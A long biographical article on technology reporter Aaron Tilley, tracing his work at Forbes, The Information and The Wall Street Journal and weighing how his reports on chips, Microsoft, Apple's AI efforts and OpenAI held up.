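# Aaron Tilley: his career and his reporting on Apple, Microsoft and artificial intelligence

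## Employers, dates and beats from 2013 to the present

Aaron Tilley is an American technology reporter who covers Apple for The Information, a subscription technology news site. He previously worked for Forbes, for The Information in an earlier stint, and for The Wall Street Journal, which he left in March 2025. His beat has moved from chips and hardware to Microsoft and then to Apple. Much of his work concerns artificial intelligence. Early on he wrote about the processors that run machine-learning models, and more recently he has covered Apple's effort to rebuild its voice assistant, Siri, on large language models.

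His latest dated report is from 2 November 2026. The Apple news site MacRumors, on its running page of summaries titled *The Information*, credits him with the details of a larger, robotic version of Apple's HomeView with a 9-inch display on a swiveling arm. On 22 April that year, The Information published an article by him alone about John Ternus, whom Apple had just announced as its next chief executive.

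| Period | Employer | Role or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2013 | Seattle Business magazine, GreenBiz Group, San Francisco Business Times | Internships |
| April 2013 to late 2017 | Forbes | Assistant producer, then reporter on chips and hardware |
| December 2017 to September 2019 | The Information | Apple and the wider hardware sector |
| September 2019 to September 2022 | The Wall Street Journal | Microsoft and enterprise technology (products sold to businesses) |
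| September 2022 to March 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | Apple |
| May 2025 to the present | The Information | Apple |

### From Forbes to the Journal

Tilley studied international studies at the University of Washington. He interned at three business publications before Forbes hired him in April 2013, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism that has reported most of his job changes. He started at Forbes as an assistant producer. By the time he left, he was a reporter who had published a scoop about an Apple Bluetooth chip and a series on AI processors. His author page at The Information begins with his coverage of semiconductors and hardware at Forbes and omits the internships and production work.

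He started at The Information on 4 December 2017. The oldest items in his archive there fit that date. One is an article of predictions for 2018, and the other is from CES 2018, the consumer electronics show held each January. The line "Subscriber since 2019" on his author page is not a hiring date, because he had already been publishing there for more than a year when 2019 began. He left for the Journal that September, and The Information rehired him in 2025.

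Chris Roush reported in *WSJ reporter Tilley moves to Apple beat* (Talking Biz News, 28 September 2022) that Tilley, who had covered Microsoft for the Journal since September 2019, was moving to the Apple beat. Tilley had previously covered Apple at The Information, and he stayed on the beat until the Journal cut its technology staff.

### The March 2025 layoffs and the return to The Information

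On Tuesday 4 March 2025 Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor in chief, told staff in a memo that technology coverage would become part of a larger Technology & Media group based in New York. Roush (2025) published the memo in *WSJ cuts tech staff, creates tech and media team*. Tucker planned to make more of the technology beats broad. "Fewer will focus narrowly on individual companies," she wrote. She also wrote that some reporters and editors in San Francisco and New York would be leaving.

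Estimates of how many technology journalists lost their jobs vary a little. Darcy (2025), in *The WSJ's Tech Sell-Off*, put the number at nearly a dozen. Nilay Patel of The Verge said "about 10 or 15" in an interview with the chief executive of the Journal's publisher, excerpted in *Dow Jones CEO Latour talks WSJ's tech news cuts* (Roush, 2025). The most exact figure comes from the list in *Here are the WSJ tech journalists whose jobs were eliminated* (Roush, 2025), published the day after the memo. The list has six reporters, including Tilley, and five editors. It leaves out two other reporters to whom the Journal offered a buyout.

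The better-known account came six days later on Daring Fireball, John Gruber's blog about Apple, in *Aaron ‘Homeboy’ Tilley Among Those Laid Off From the WSJ's Tech Staff*. The nickname comes from text messages in a lawsuit that Apple brought against one of Tilley's former sources. Gruber links to Talking Biz News for Tucker's memo, so the two accounts may not be independent, and Roush's list is the one to cite. A statement from the union that represents Journal reporters gives the list some support. Roush (2025), in *WSJ lays off reporters in San Francisco, New York*, reported that the union said on the day of the cuts that the paper had laid off six union members. That matches the number of reporters on the list, though the union gave no names.

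It is less clear why the Journal chose these people. Gruber wrote that the Journal cut reporters who focused on specific companies. This is mostly right, because the list includes the reporters who covered Apple, Google, Microsoft and other business software companies, and the chip makers. But it also includes Alexa Corse, who covered social media and AI across the industry. Tilley's job was plainly the kind Tucker wanted fewer of, which is enough to explain the decision without any judgment of his work. Gruber, a critic of Tilley's Apple coverage, wondered whether the lawsuit had played a part but said he had no idea.

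The union filed a grievance over the way management had split some San Francisco technology reporters into separate departments, which it argued may have weakened their seniority protection. By 9 May, Oliver Darcy was reporting that the Journal appeared to be bringing company beats back, according to *WSJ does a 180 on the tech team shakeup* (Roush, 2025).

Tilley had a new job by then. *WSJ reporter Tilley returning to The Information* (Roush, 2025) announced it on 26 March, and The Information's own hiring notice gave 5 May as his starting date. Neither announcement mentions the layoff. Roush's calls Tilley a "Wall Street Journal reporter", three weeks after the same site had published his name among the eliminated jobs. The Information wrote only that he was returning "after more than five years" at the Journal. The omission is not evidence against the layoff, since employers rarely mention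 one when welcoming a new hire, but a reader who saw only these two notices would assume he had resigned.

In his Daring Fireball post, Gruber also mistakenly describes Tilley as the Journal's Apple reporter "for the last 6 years", an error others are likely to repeat. The dated notices indicate that Tilley covered Apple for about two years and five months, from late September 2022 to early March 2025. He was at the Journal for only about five and a half years in total, and spent more than half of that time covering Microsoft. The paper's Apple coverage between 2019 and 2022 is therefore not necessarily his.

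### Co-authors

Tilley often shares a byline, and his most frequent co-author at The Information is Wayne Ma. The Information's archive page, *Aaron Tilley*, lists at least seven shared bylines between his return in May 2025 and the end of that year, six of them with Ma. Their joint stories from those months include pieces on Apple's satellite plans, its losses in the competition for AI researchers and who would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive. Valida Pau joined them on a story about Apple's reluctance to make large acquisitions, and Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa joined them on one about OpenAI's recruitment of Apple hardware staff. The seventh story, written with Michael Roddan, was about a presidential pardon.

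Tilley and Ma also worked together during his first spell at The Information, when they compiled a 2019 chart of the people who held power at Apple. Tilley wrote more often with Kevin McLaughlin in those years, sharing at least four bylines. Their stories included a long 2018 history of Siri's troubles and a report, marked as exclusive by The Information, that the head of Siri was out. Osawa, Priya Anand, Nick Wingfield, Matt Drange, Cory Weinberg, Serena Saitto and Jessica Lessin, the site's founder, each shared one byline with him in that period. Amir Efrati has also written with him at The Information.

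At the Journal, Tilley's co-authors included Emily Glazer and Tom Dotan. Dotan, like Tilley, had worked at The Information. He was covering Microsoft by 2025 and lost his job in the same round of cuts.

A shared byline does not show who found the source, obtained a document or wrote the text, so it is hard to credit or blame one reporter. For the stories with Ma in particular, it is fair to attribute the reporting, and any credit or blame for the outcome, to both Tilley and Ma.

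### How to read the byline

Most items under Tilley's name at The Information are short briefs rather than original investigations. The briefs often pass on a company announcement or another outlet's report, while the site's exclusives present facts that no other outlet has published. For example, three runs of five consecutive items from autumn 2018 each contain four briefs and one longer piece. Only one of the three longer pieces, on layoffs at the chip maker Qualcomm, is labeled an exclusive. The other two are an interview and a report from a conference.

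The label above the headline is a better guide than the byline for telling Tilley's exclusives from his briefs. Some versions of The Information's archive print no author on the briefs, while another puts "By Aaron Tilley" on both. *Apple Acquires Small AI Startup Focused on Home Security Cameras* is labeled "Briefing", and *The Seven-Year Itch*, a history of Siri by Tilley and McLaughlin, is labeled "Exclusive". An accurate brief can still reveal little about Tilley's own sources, because the facts may have come from a press release or a competitor. All seven of the shared bylines counted above for 2025 are on exclusives. During his first spell at The Information, he also published exclusives alone, including one on Apple's discussions about buying part of Intel's modem business.

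Second-hand summaries also make it difficult to tell who wrote a story, because sites such as MacRumors often credit "The Information" without naming a reporter. MacRumors did this at the top of its September 2026 summary of a report that Apple was considering selling an AI server. Tilley covers Apple for The Information, but Ma's record shows that it would be unsafe to assume Tilley wrote every Apple story it runs.

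Reporting on Apple depends heavily on unnamed sources, who give a reporter information on condition that the article does not identify them. Tilley and McLaughlin's history of Siri is unusually open about its sources. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *The Information Looks at the History of Siri*, they wrote that they had interviewed a dozen former employees who had worked on Siri or on fitting it into Apple's other products. Most would speak only anonymously, because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation from Apple executives. Those reasons are believable, and twelve people with direct experience are much stronger support than one person "familiar with the matter". But all twelve had left Apple, so they may have had old grievances, and their knowledge of its plans would have stopped when they left. When a source is a named executive, readers can check who is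 speaking, but the executive has a company to promote. One example is Tilley's 2018 interview with the chip maker Xilinx, which The Information headlined with the company's hope of a "breakout moment" in AI.

The verb in a headline deserves as much attention as the sources, because companies consider many things that they never do. A report that two companies are talking is correct if they were talking, whatever happens later. In March 2018 Tilley and McLaughlin wrote a piece that The Information headlined "Intel Said to Be Mulling Acquisition Bid for Broadcom". Intel never bought Broadcom, but that does not make the report false, since Tilley and McLaughlin claimed only that Intel was considering a bid.

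The Siri overhaul took the opposite course, and his briefs show its stages. In the summer of 2025 The Information reported that Apple was "in talks" with Google about supplying the AI model, with a decision still several weeks off. That autumn it reported that Apple was "finalizing" the move, at a price of $1 billion a year. The two companies didn't announce that Google's Gemini models would help power Siri until January 2026. Before then, neither had made a public commitment, and a deal described as "finalizing" could still have failed. The same caution applies to hardware. Tilley's report describes the robotic HomeView of November 2026 as a prototype, which Apple can change or cancel without making the report wrong.

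## Reporting on chips and hardware at Forbes and The Information, 2013 to 2019

While Tilley was at Forbes, neural networks made processors a subject of general news. A neural network learns from examples by repeating simple arithmetic a huge number of times. Conventional processors, such as Intel's for PCs and servers, do a few calculations at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands at once because video games need every pixel on the screen colored together, and this also suits neural networks well. Fortune (2015) reported that by November 2015 GPUs were already the best option for programmers using TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and that most GPUs came from Nvidia.

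The biggest buyers of chips then began designing their own. Google announced its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip built for neural networks, in May 2016. Only a very large company has enough machines to justify the cost of designing such a chip, but several were large enough. ETCentric's *Tech Companies Challenge Intel by Building Their Own Chips* (2018) cites an estimate by Shane Rau of the research firm IDC that about ten companies bought some 35 percent of the world's server chips. Nvidia's best customers were therefore also its most likely competitors, a tension Tilley wrote about repeatedly.

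### The Apple Bluetooth chip

In August 2016 Forbes reported that Apple was developing wireless earbuds around its own Bluetooth chip. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Wireless Earbuds With Custom Bluetooth Chip* (2016) summarizes the story, which cited one source with knowledge of Apple's plans. The chip was supposed to give longer battery life than ordinary Bluetooth chips, and used technology from Passif Semiconductor, a start-up Apple had bought in 2013. Apple had meant to launch the product in 2015, but problems with Bluetooth performance delayed it. MacRumors credits only Forbes, but the subject matches the Apple scoop credited to Tilley when he left the magazine.

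Reisinger (2016), covering the same story in *Apple’s Wireless Earbuds Could Replace the iPhone 7’s Headphone Jack*, wrote that the earbuds could arrive with that year's iPhone. A month later, in September, Apple confirmed the main claim when it announced AirPods, with a wireless chip called the W1, alongside the iPhone 7. It did not ship them until December.

The details are harder to check because Apple hasn't talked much about the W1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*. The claims that the chip drew on Passif's work and that a 2015 launch was missed depend largely on what one unnamed person told Forbes. If Bluetooth performance was the obstacle, Apple overcame it. Most reviewers thought AirPods kept a connection better than other wireless headphones, and IEEE Spectrum credits the W1. Apple didn't put its first in-house Wi-Fi and Bluetooth processor, which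 TechSpot calls a "major milestone", into iPhones until 2025.

### "The New Intel"

Forbes published *The New Intel*, a magazine feature about Nvidia, in December 2016. It fits Tilley's series on AI and the chip industry and is probably his work, but two online reprints omit the byline. Without the original page, it is safer to cite the feature to Forbes.

The feature compares Nvidia's place in the early 21st century to Intel's in the 1990s. It traces that position to CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia released in 2006. CUDA let researchers program a GPU in something close to an ordinary computer language, instead of the low-level machine code they had needed before. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student in Toronto, trained a neural network on 1.2 million images using two Nvidia gaming cards. The network won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate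 of about 15 percent, compared with around 25 percent for the previous year's best. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon were soon buying more and more of Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia was still fairly small. Forbes put its revenue at $5 billion, more than half of it from gaming, and its market value at $50 billion. Nvidia had over 70 percent of the GPU market, while Intel had 99 percent of the market for data center processors. Nvidia's chips could speed up Intel's but not replace them. The analyst Jon Peddie thought the odds favored Nvidia but told Forbes, "I wouldn't give it to them just yet."

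The comparison with Intel turned out to be, if anything, too modest. By late 2024 Nvidia's market value was above $3 trillion and Intel's was $84 billion, according to *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), a white paper on trends in AI. Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 was $215.9 billion, about 43 times the figure in the feature. Nvidia also now sells its own central processors, under the name Grace.

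Others shared this view of Nvidia. Its shares had already risen by almost 200 percent in a year, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Forbes that if his firm were a hedge fund, it would put all its money into the company. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Surges in 2016 Using Graphics Chips to Challenge Intel* (2016) also covered Nvidia's challenge to Intel that month. The feature deserves more credit for explaining why Nvidia was winning than for noticing it first.

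Its account of the competition has held up only in part. Intel had just bought Nervana, an AI chip start-up, and claimed that the technology would make deep learning 100 times faster by 2020, but it abandoned the Nervana chips early that year. Nvidia's customers have kept pursuing their own chips. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) reported that in July 2026 nearly every major AI company was making its own chips or considering it, and that one of the main reasons was to rely less on Nvidia. It added that designing a chip is easier than securing the factory capacity, memory and packaging to make it in quantity.

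### First articles at The Information

Tilley continued to cover the same subject at The Information. The earliest article in The Information's list of his work is "The AI Chip Startups Looking to Take On Nvidia", from December 2017. By early 2018 at least five such companies had each raised more than $100 million from investors, but none has displaced Nvidia. Fortune took Nvidia's December 2025 deal with one AI chip start-up, Groq, as a sign that the economics of making these chips were "still unsettled".

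His second article, a 2017 exclusive, was about Google hiring Apple staff to expand its work on mobile chips. Google had recently put its first custom phone chip, an image processor, into the Pixel 2, and it introduced a full phone processor, Tensor, in 2021. Before Tensor came out, Tilley published another exclusive in The Information, "Former Apple Chip Engineers Leave Google". The hiring therefore turned out less well than the 2017 article alone would suggest.

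### The prediction about Microsoft and Amazon

On 29 December 2017, less than four weeks after he started at The Information, Tilley published "Why Microsoft, Amazon Will Make Their Own AI Chips". It was part of a series of year-end predictions by the site's reporters. According to the site, he contributed again for 2026.

In the free preview, Tilley reasoned that a company competing in AI needs huge amounts of data, talented engineers and "colossal amounts of computing power". Nvidia's graphics chips supplied much of that power, but he saw signs that this might change. The preview breaks off at "I predict that 2018 will be the year", so the fairest test of his prediction is whether the two companies named in the headline announced AI chips by the end of 2018.

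Both companies already had a start in chips. Amazon had bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Microsoft was already running AI in its data centers on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that a buyer can reprogram after manufacture. In July 2017 it had also unveiled an AI processor it had designed for its HoloLens headset, as *Microsoft Is Designing Its Own AI Chips for the Next HoloLens* (Pressman, 2017) reported. Read literally, half of Tilley's headline had come true five months before he wrote it. The prediction is only interesting if it refers to data center chips that could do the work of Nvidia's, as his opening suggests.

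| Date | Company | AI chip announced | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Microsoft | HoloLens AI processor | Headset |
| November 2018 | Amazon | Inferentia | Running trained models in data centers |
| September 2020 | Amazon | AZ1, made with MediaTek | Echo smart speakers |
| December 2020 | Amazon | Trainium | Training models in data centers |
| November 2023 | Microsoft | Maia 100 | Training and running models in data centers |

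Tilley was right that both companies would make their own AI chips, but only Amazon met the deadline. It did so with about a month to spare, although its cloud customers couldn't use Inferentia until late 2019. Microsoft was almost five years late. In December 2018, The New York Times wrote only that Microsoft had "indicated" it was working on AI chips, in an article excerpted by the blogger pbokelly in *Amazon’s Homegrown Chips Threaten Silicon Valley Giant Intel* (2018). Two years later, Microsoft was still looking to make its own chips, according to ETCentric's *Chipmakers Intel, Nvidia Now Compete with Their Customers* (2020).

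Both companies still relied on Nvidia after making their own chips. In late 2024, Amazon's engineers were still trying to reduce Nvidia's dominance of a market worth more than $100 billion, Day, King and Bass (2024) reported in *Amazon Plans to Rival Nvidia With Its Own AI Chips*. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that Amazon's chips tended to be a generation behind Nvidia's in performance, and Amazon was reportedly competing on price instead. Amazon's position has since improved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Uber all use its Trainium chips through its cloud service, and Amazon may start selling the chips to other companies, according to eWeek's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips*.

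### The Amazon chip for Alexa

In February 2018, six weeks after the prediction, Tilley had a source and reported that Amazon was designing an AI chip for devices that run Alexa, its voice assistant. The Information's archive labels the story an exclusive and gives him the only byline. Voicebot's *Amazon Developing AI Chip to Make Alexa Faster* also credits the story to him but misspells his name as "Tilly".

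An Echo speaker at that time could recognize its wake word on its own but sent almost everything else to Amazon's servers and waited for a reply. A chip that ran speech recognition inside the speaker would shorten the wait. Tilley quoted one named expert on this point, Babblabs chief executive Chris Rowen. He relied on a single person familiar with Amazon's plans for the existence of the project, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reportedly doubles down on silicon, developing an AI chip* (2018), which noted that Amazon had not confirmed it. The story named Annapurna Labs as the developer. The analyst Pat Moorhead told SiliconANGLE that a custom AI chip didn't make much sense when Amazon could buy so many on the open market.

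Other outlets often repeated one figure from the story, and some distorted it. Slashdot's *Amazon Is Designing Custom AI Chips For Alexa* (2018), drawing on The Verge, says that hiring and acquisitions had left Amazon with "nearly 450 people with chip expertise on staff". Fox Business' *Is the Latest Tech Giant to Pursue Custom Silicon* calls them "450 chip engineers", but people with chip expertise do not necessarily work as chip engineers. The figure also isn't the size of the Alexa chip team, because it covers all of Amazon, including the cloud division, which Digital Trends reported was hiring chip engineers too.

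The story's central claim proved correct. Amazon announced the AZ1 in September 2020, two and a half years after the story. A 2021 report from The Verge, as copied by Techyes, describes Amazon's Echo chip as a joint project with MediaTek, intended to make Alexa respond faster. Tilley had given the same purpose, but MediaTek's involvement leaves Annapurna's role uncertain. The current versions, the AZ3 and AZ3 Pro, run AI on the device, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon's devices chief, Panos Panay, now says openly that the company makes its own chips for its devices, though it still buys some from Qualcomm and others.

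Neither the Alexa story nor the prediction supports the other, because a small processor in a speaker does not compete with the GPUs in a data center. Amazon developed chips for both speakers and data centers.

### Apple's modems, the smart home and Siri

Tilley's best-supported Apple reports from this period concern modems, the chips that connect a phone to a cellular network. In late 2018 he alone wrote a story, labeled an exclusive by The Information, that Apple was developing its own modem. The report was correct, but Apple did not release a phone with one until February 2025, more than six years later. By then he had written about the modem's difficulties for the Journal. In June 2019 he reported that Apple was in talks to buy Intel's German modem unit, a story The Information also lists as an exclusive. In July Apple agreed to buy most of Intel's smartphone modem business for $1 billion,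 a larger purchase than the one in his headline.

He also covered the smart home. On 8 January 2018, The Information published his article on how far Amazon and Google had overshadowed Apple's ambitions for HomeKit, its software for controlling lights, locks and appliances. According to one outside product developer, Apple had promised about three years earlier to show HomeKit gadgets in every Apple store. On 17 January, Tilley wrote that smart speakers, then as cheap as $30, could become much more expensive if chipmakers got what they wanted, and that this might slow the market's growth. Soon afterward he, Saitto and Lessin reported that Ring, which makes video doorbells, was raising money at a valuation of close to $1 billion. Amazon bought Ring within weeks, reportedly for more than that.

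Tilley and McLaughlin's 2018 history of Siri has lasted better than most of this work because it explains a problem that Apple took years to address. Former employees told them that Apple had rushed Siri into the iPhone in 2011, before the technology was ready, and that its engineers had argued ever since about whether to patch it or start again. They later broke the news that Apple had removed Bill Stasior, who had run the Siri group since 2012, as its head. In August 2019 The Information reported that Stasior had joined Microsoft, which Tilley would soon cover.

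## Covering Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI at The Wall Street Journal, 2019 to 2025

Tilley covered Microsoft for his first three years at the Journal and began covering Apple in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. He left the Microsoft beat just before the company's stake in OpenAI became a major technology story, and most of his Journal reporting on AI is about Apple.

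### Microsoft: headsets, games and cloud contracts

In January 2022 Tilley reported that Microsoft had lost around 100 people in a year from the team behind HoloLens, its augmented-reality headset, which lays digital images over the wearer's view of the real world. He based the total on former employees' accounts and online job profiles. He could document more than 70 of the departures through LinkedIn profiles, which showed that more than 40 of those people had joined Meta. Any reader could have repeated the LinkedIn search, which is rare for a story about staff turnover.

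The losses came to only about 7 percent of the group's roughly 1,500 people, and Microsoft told Tilley that attrition was a regular challenge. His reporting on a US Army contract, which Microsoft said could be worth more than $20 billion over ten years, was more revealing. Former employees told him that Microsoft hadn't hired enough engineers for the extra work and was struggling to build good night vision into the headset.

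Later events confirmed these doubts. By late 2022 the Journal was reporting serious problems with HoloLens, which had sold only about 300,000 units in seven years, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft stopped making it in October 2024 and agreed in February 2025 to hand the Army program to the defense company Anduril. Microsoft never released the cheaper consumer version that former employees had described to Tilley.

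Tilley also shared a byline with Cara Lombardo and Kirsten Grind on the Journal's 18 January 2022 story about Microsoft's agreement to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard. Most of the article covered the public announcement, in which Microsoft said that Bobby Kotick would continue as Activision's chief executive. But people familiar with the plans told the Journal that he would leave once the deal closed. It closed in October 2023, three months later than Microsoft had expected, and Kotick left at the end of that year.

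His other main subject was cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power over the internet. He wrote about cloud companies that invested in prospective customers. These investments appeal to cloud companies because the customers can spend some of the money on the investor's services. For example, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, with $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to run its systems on Microsoft's cloud.

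In July 2022 the Journal reported that Microsoft was recruiting other cloud companies to lobby against Amazon's dominance of US government contracts. Microsoft had given them talking points in favor of requiring major government projects to use more than one cloud provider. It had approached Google, Oracle, VMware, Dell, IBM and HP, according to the story's opening, reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft Asks Google, Oracle To Help Crimp Amazon's US Government Cloud Leadership*. Tilley explained the story five days later on a Journal podcast, *Microsoft Rallies Rivals to Crimp Amazon’s Government Cloud Dominance* (2022). The story was well sourced, since the Journal had spoken to unnamed people and seen a document, which SiliconANGLE (2022) described as Microsoft's.

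That December the Pentagon divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). The Pentagon had decided in July 2021 to use several providers, when it canceled an earlier contract awarded to Microsoft alone. That was a year before the Journal's story, so the decision should not be credited to the lobbying.

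None of the Microsoft stories readily traceable to Tilley is about OpenAI, although he may have covered the partnership in routine news items. Tom Dotan is the reporter to look for on that subject. The Journal hired him to cover Microsoft in January 2023 (Roush, 2023, *WSJ hires Dotan to cover Microsoft and business tech*), the month Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. In *The Trials of Satya Nadella*, Dotan (2026) recalls covering the company during its "AI renaissance" and says he helped create the legend of its chief executive.

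### Apple's modem and server chips

In 2018, while at The Information, Tilley reported that Apple was developing its own modem. Apple still didn't have one five years later, when Tilley and Yang (2023) reported in *Inside Apple’s Spectacular Failure to Build a Key Part* that it had spent several years and billions of dollars on the chip and had planned to put it in that September's iPhones. In tests in late 2022, the chip was too slow and overheated easily, and its circuit board would have taken up half the phone. Tilley and his co-author, Yang Jie, also reported together on Apple's server chips.

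Former Apple engineers and executives told them that the obstacles were largely of Apple's own making. According to the technology site BGR, the reasons given in the full article included poor communication and disagreement among managers over whether Apple should design the chip at all. According to the article, the prototype was about three years behind Qualcomm's best modem. Jaydeep Ranade, a former wireless director at Apple who spoke on the record, called it "ridiculous" to think that Apple could build a modem just because it built other chips so well. Ranade had left in 2018, the year the project began, so he could speak to the difficulty of the task but had no inside knowledge of the failed tests. The article's account of those tests relied on unnamed sources.

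Apple released its first phone with an in-house modem, the iPhone 16e, in February 2025, 17 months after the article. The release shows that Ranade was too pessimistic and that "Spectacular Failure" was too strong a headline for a project still under way, but it does not contradict the account of the missed deadline. AppleInsider's *What's really going on with Apple's modem chip efforts?* had disputed that Apple was out of its depth, arguing that the company knew from the start how hard the work would be. AppleInsider was right about the eventual outcome, but Apple could have known this and still missed its deadline through bad management.

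On 6 May 2024, Tilley and Yang (2024) reported in *Apple Is Developing AI Chips for Data Centers* that Apple was designing a chip to run AI software in data centers, under the code name Project ACDC, for Apple Chips in Data Center. They attributed this to people familiar with the matter. Apple declined to comment. According to the data center trade site DCD, they also reported that Apple was working with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and that the new chip would probably focus on running finished AI models (inference) rather than training them.

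Apple confirmed part of this within weeks, announcing in June that its new AI features would send harder requests to servers built with its own chips. This supported the claim that Apple wanted its own processors in data centers, but not the claim that it was designing a new one for the purpose, because the servers reportedly used M2 Ultras, which Apple had designed for desktop Macs. The Information supported the second claim in December 2024, when it reported, also from unnamed sources, that Apple was developing a dedicated AI server chip with Broadcom.

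Tilley and Yang had written that it was uncertain when Apple would unveil the chip, "if ever". The hedge is reasonable for a secret project, but it also means that Apple's later silence could not prove them wrong.

### Why Apple fell behind in AI

On 5 June 2024, five days before Apple presented its AI plans to developers, the Journal published "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race", with Tilley as the only named author. The article opened with two competing plans for Siri within Apple. Project Blackbird was a complete rebuild that could run on an iPhone without an internet connection and would have let outside developers add abilities. Siri X was a more modest plan to move existing Siri software from Apple's servers onto the phone. Apple chose Siri X and unveiled it in 2021. Tilley attributed the account to people familiar with the work.

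John Gruber responded the next day on Daring Fireball with *How The Wall Street Journal Fell Behind* (2024), which makes two criticisms of the article. One is that its best material was old. Wayne Ma, now Tilley's most frequent co-author, had told the same story in The Information in April 2023, and Gruber prints the passages together. Ma had reported both code names, the same outcome and the same excitement over the demonstrations. He also named the engineers in charge of the competing projects and wrote that five former Siri employees had described Blackbird to him. Tilley may have confirmed the story with his own sources, which would have some value, but his opening added little for anyone who had read Ma's article.

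Gruber also criticized Tilley's explanation, which was that Apple prided itself on perfection and had little tolerance for the errors that AI models make. Tilley quoted Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said of Apple, "They won't release something until it's perfect." Gruber asked how this fitted with Siri, which Apple had been selling for more than a decade and was plainly not perfect.

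Gruber was right, and Apple's new AI summaries of phone notifications soon became a better example than Siri. In December 2024 they attributed a false news story to the BBC, and Apple suspended them for news apps the following month. Apple had released an unreliable AI feature to the public, which Domingos had said it would not do.

The headline has proved more accurate. In March 2025 Apple confirmed that the improved Siri it had announced the previous June would take longer than expected, and it withdrew an advertisement for the new features. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported growing concern that the company, which had already trailed its main competitors in June 2024, was falling further behind. Gruber suspected that an editor had assigned Tilley the story with the headline already written, but he offered no evidence.

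### The OpenAI investment talks

On 29 August 2024 Dotan and Tilley reported in the Journal that Apple was in talks to invest in OpenAI, whose ChatGPT Apple had chosen in June as a partner for its AI features. They attributed the details of the fundraising to "people familiar with the situation" and said they had not been able to learn how much Apple or Microsoft would invest, as the extract in MacDailyNews' *Apple in talks to invest in OpenAI* shows.

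Late on 27 September the Journal reported that Apple had left the talks. MacDailyNews' *Apple drops out of talks to join OpenAI investment round* (2024) reproduces the opening, which calls the withdrawal "an 11th hour end" because OpenAI expected to close the round the following week. Dotan wrote this second report with Berber Jin, and Tilley's name is not on it. It cited one "knowledgeable person" for the withdrawal, while the August story had cited several people.

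OpenAI closed the round on 2 October, so it is possible to check the August report claim by claim.

| Claim on 29 August 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Apple is in talks to invest | Apple did not invest, and neither company announced that there had been talks |
| The round would value OpenAI above $100 billion | $157 billion |
| The round would total several billion dollars | $6.6 billion |
| Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, is leading it | Thrive led it |
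| Microsoft is expected to take part | Microsoft invested |

The four claims about the round itself were correct, which suggests that the sources knew about OpenAI's fundraising. The claim about Apple is harder to judge, because Apple could have been in talks even though it was not among the final investors. The September report that Apple had left the talks gives some support to the August one, since it implies that Apple had been in them. But the support is limited because both stories came from the same newspaper and Dotan worked on both. If he had been misled in August, he could have repeated the mistake in September.

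The outcome also doesn't show how close Apple came to investing. The August report gave no amount or agreed terms, so readers had no reason to think a deal was nearly done, but some thought so anyway. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler, who had predicted such an investment in May, described Apple as "on the verge" of making one in *Of Course Apple is Investing in OpenAI*. PhoneArena's *Apple no longer courting OpenAI like before* later said the Journal had reported that Apple "would participate" in the round, which Dotan and Tilley had not written.

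Apple's reasons for leaving the talks are unknown. Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *WSJ* (2024), pointed to turmoil in OpenAI's leadership and to a New York Times report that OpenAI expected to lose roughly $5 billion that year. Siegler also mentioned the turmoil. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses by outsiders.

### Apple's lawsuit against Andrew Aude

Apple sued one of its former software engineers, Andrew Aude, in California Superior Court on 18 March 2024, according to PhoneArena's *Suit explains why Apple engineer texted leaks to the media*. Aude had joined Apple in 2016 and worked on battery performance. Apple accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement with the company by leaking information to journalists and to employees of other technology companies. It sued only Aude, not Tilley, the Journal or The Information.

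According to the complaint, data from Aude's work iPhone showed more than 1,400 encrypted communications with one Journal journalist in four months, or about a dozen a day. MacRumors (2024) reported that Aude "sent" that many messages, but the complaint, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple sues former iOS engineer for leaking Journal app*, describes communications "with" the journalist, so the total may include replies. Apple also alleged that he sent over 10,000 texts to a different journalist, a woman at The Information.

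The allegation that matters most for Tilley's record is Apple's claim that, around April 2023, Aude read the final feature list for an unannounced app over the phone to a Journal journalist, whom he called "Homeboy". That month the Journal published Tilley's "Apple Plans iPhone Journaling App in Expansion of Health Initiatives". Apple announced the app, called Journal, in June and released it in December, so the report was correct.

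The passages that 9to5Mac quotes from the complaint do not name the journalist. MacRumors put Tilley's article next to the allegation without stating a connection. 9to5Mac wrote that Apple's example "clearly refers to" his report and pointed to the timing shown in one of Aude's screenshots. Gruber went further in Daring Fireball's *Apple Sues Former Employee for Leaking to Reporters* (2024), where he called him "Aaron 'Homeboy' Tilley". The inference is strong because the subject, the newspaper and the month all match, but no court ruled on it. None of these accounts includes a comment from Tilley or the Journal, and reporters rarely confirm who their unnamed sources are.

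Apple also linked Aude to other stories, in less detail. It alleged that in May 2023 he told a Journal journalist about Apple's internal product development policies and that the journalist published an article on the subject that month. Apple counted at least five news articles based on his leaks but did not attribute all of them to the Journal. These allegations are not enough to conclude that Aude was behind Tilley's other reports from those years.

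In its complaint, Apple also alleged that Aude had admitted leaking to "kill" products and features he disliked, and that before one article appeared he wrote to the Journal journalist that he could not "wait for chaos to break out". If this is true, the journalist had a source who had access to real documents and wanted to do damage. The documents would make a report more likely to be accurate, but the motive could still affect which facts reached the reporter, and readers of an article with unnamed sources cannot take that motive into account.

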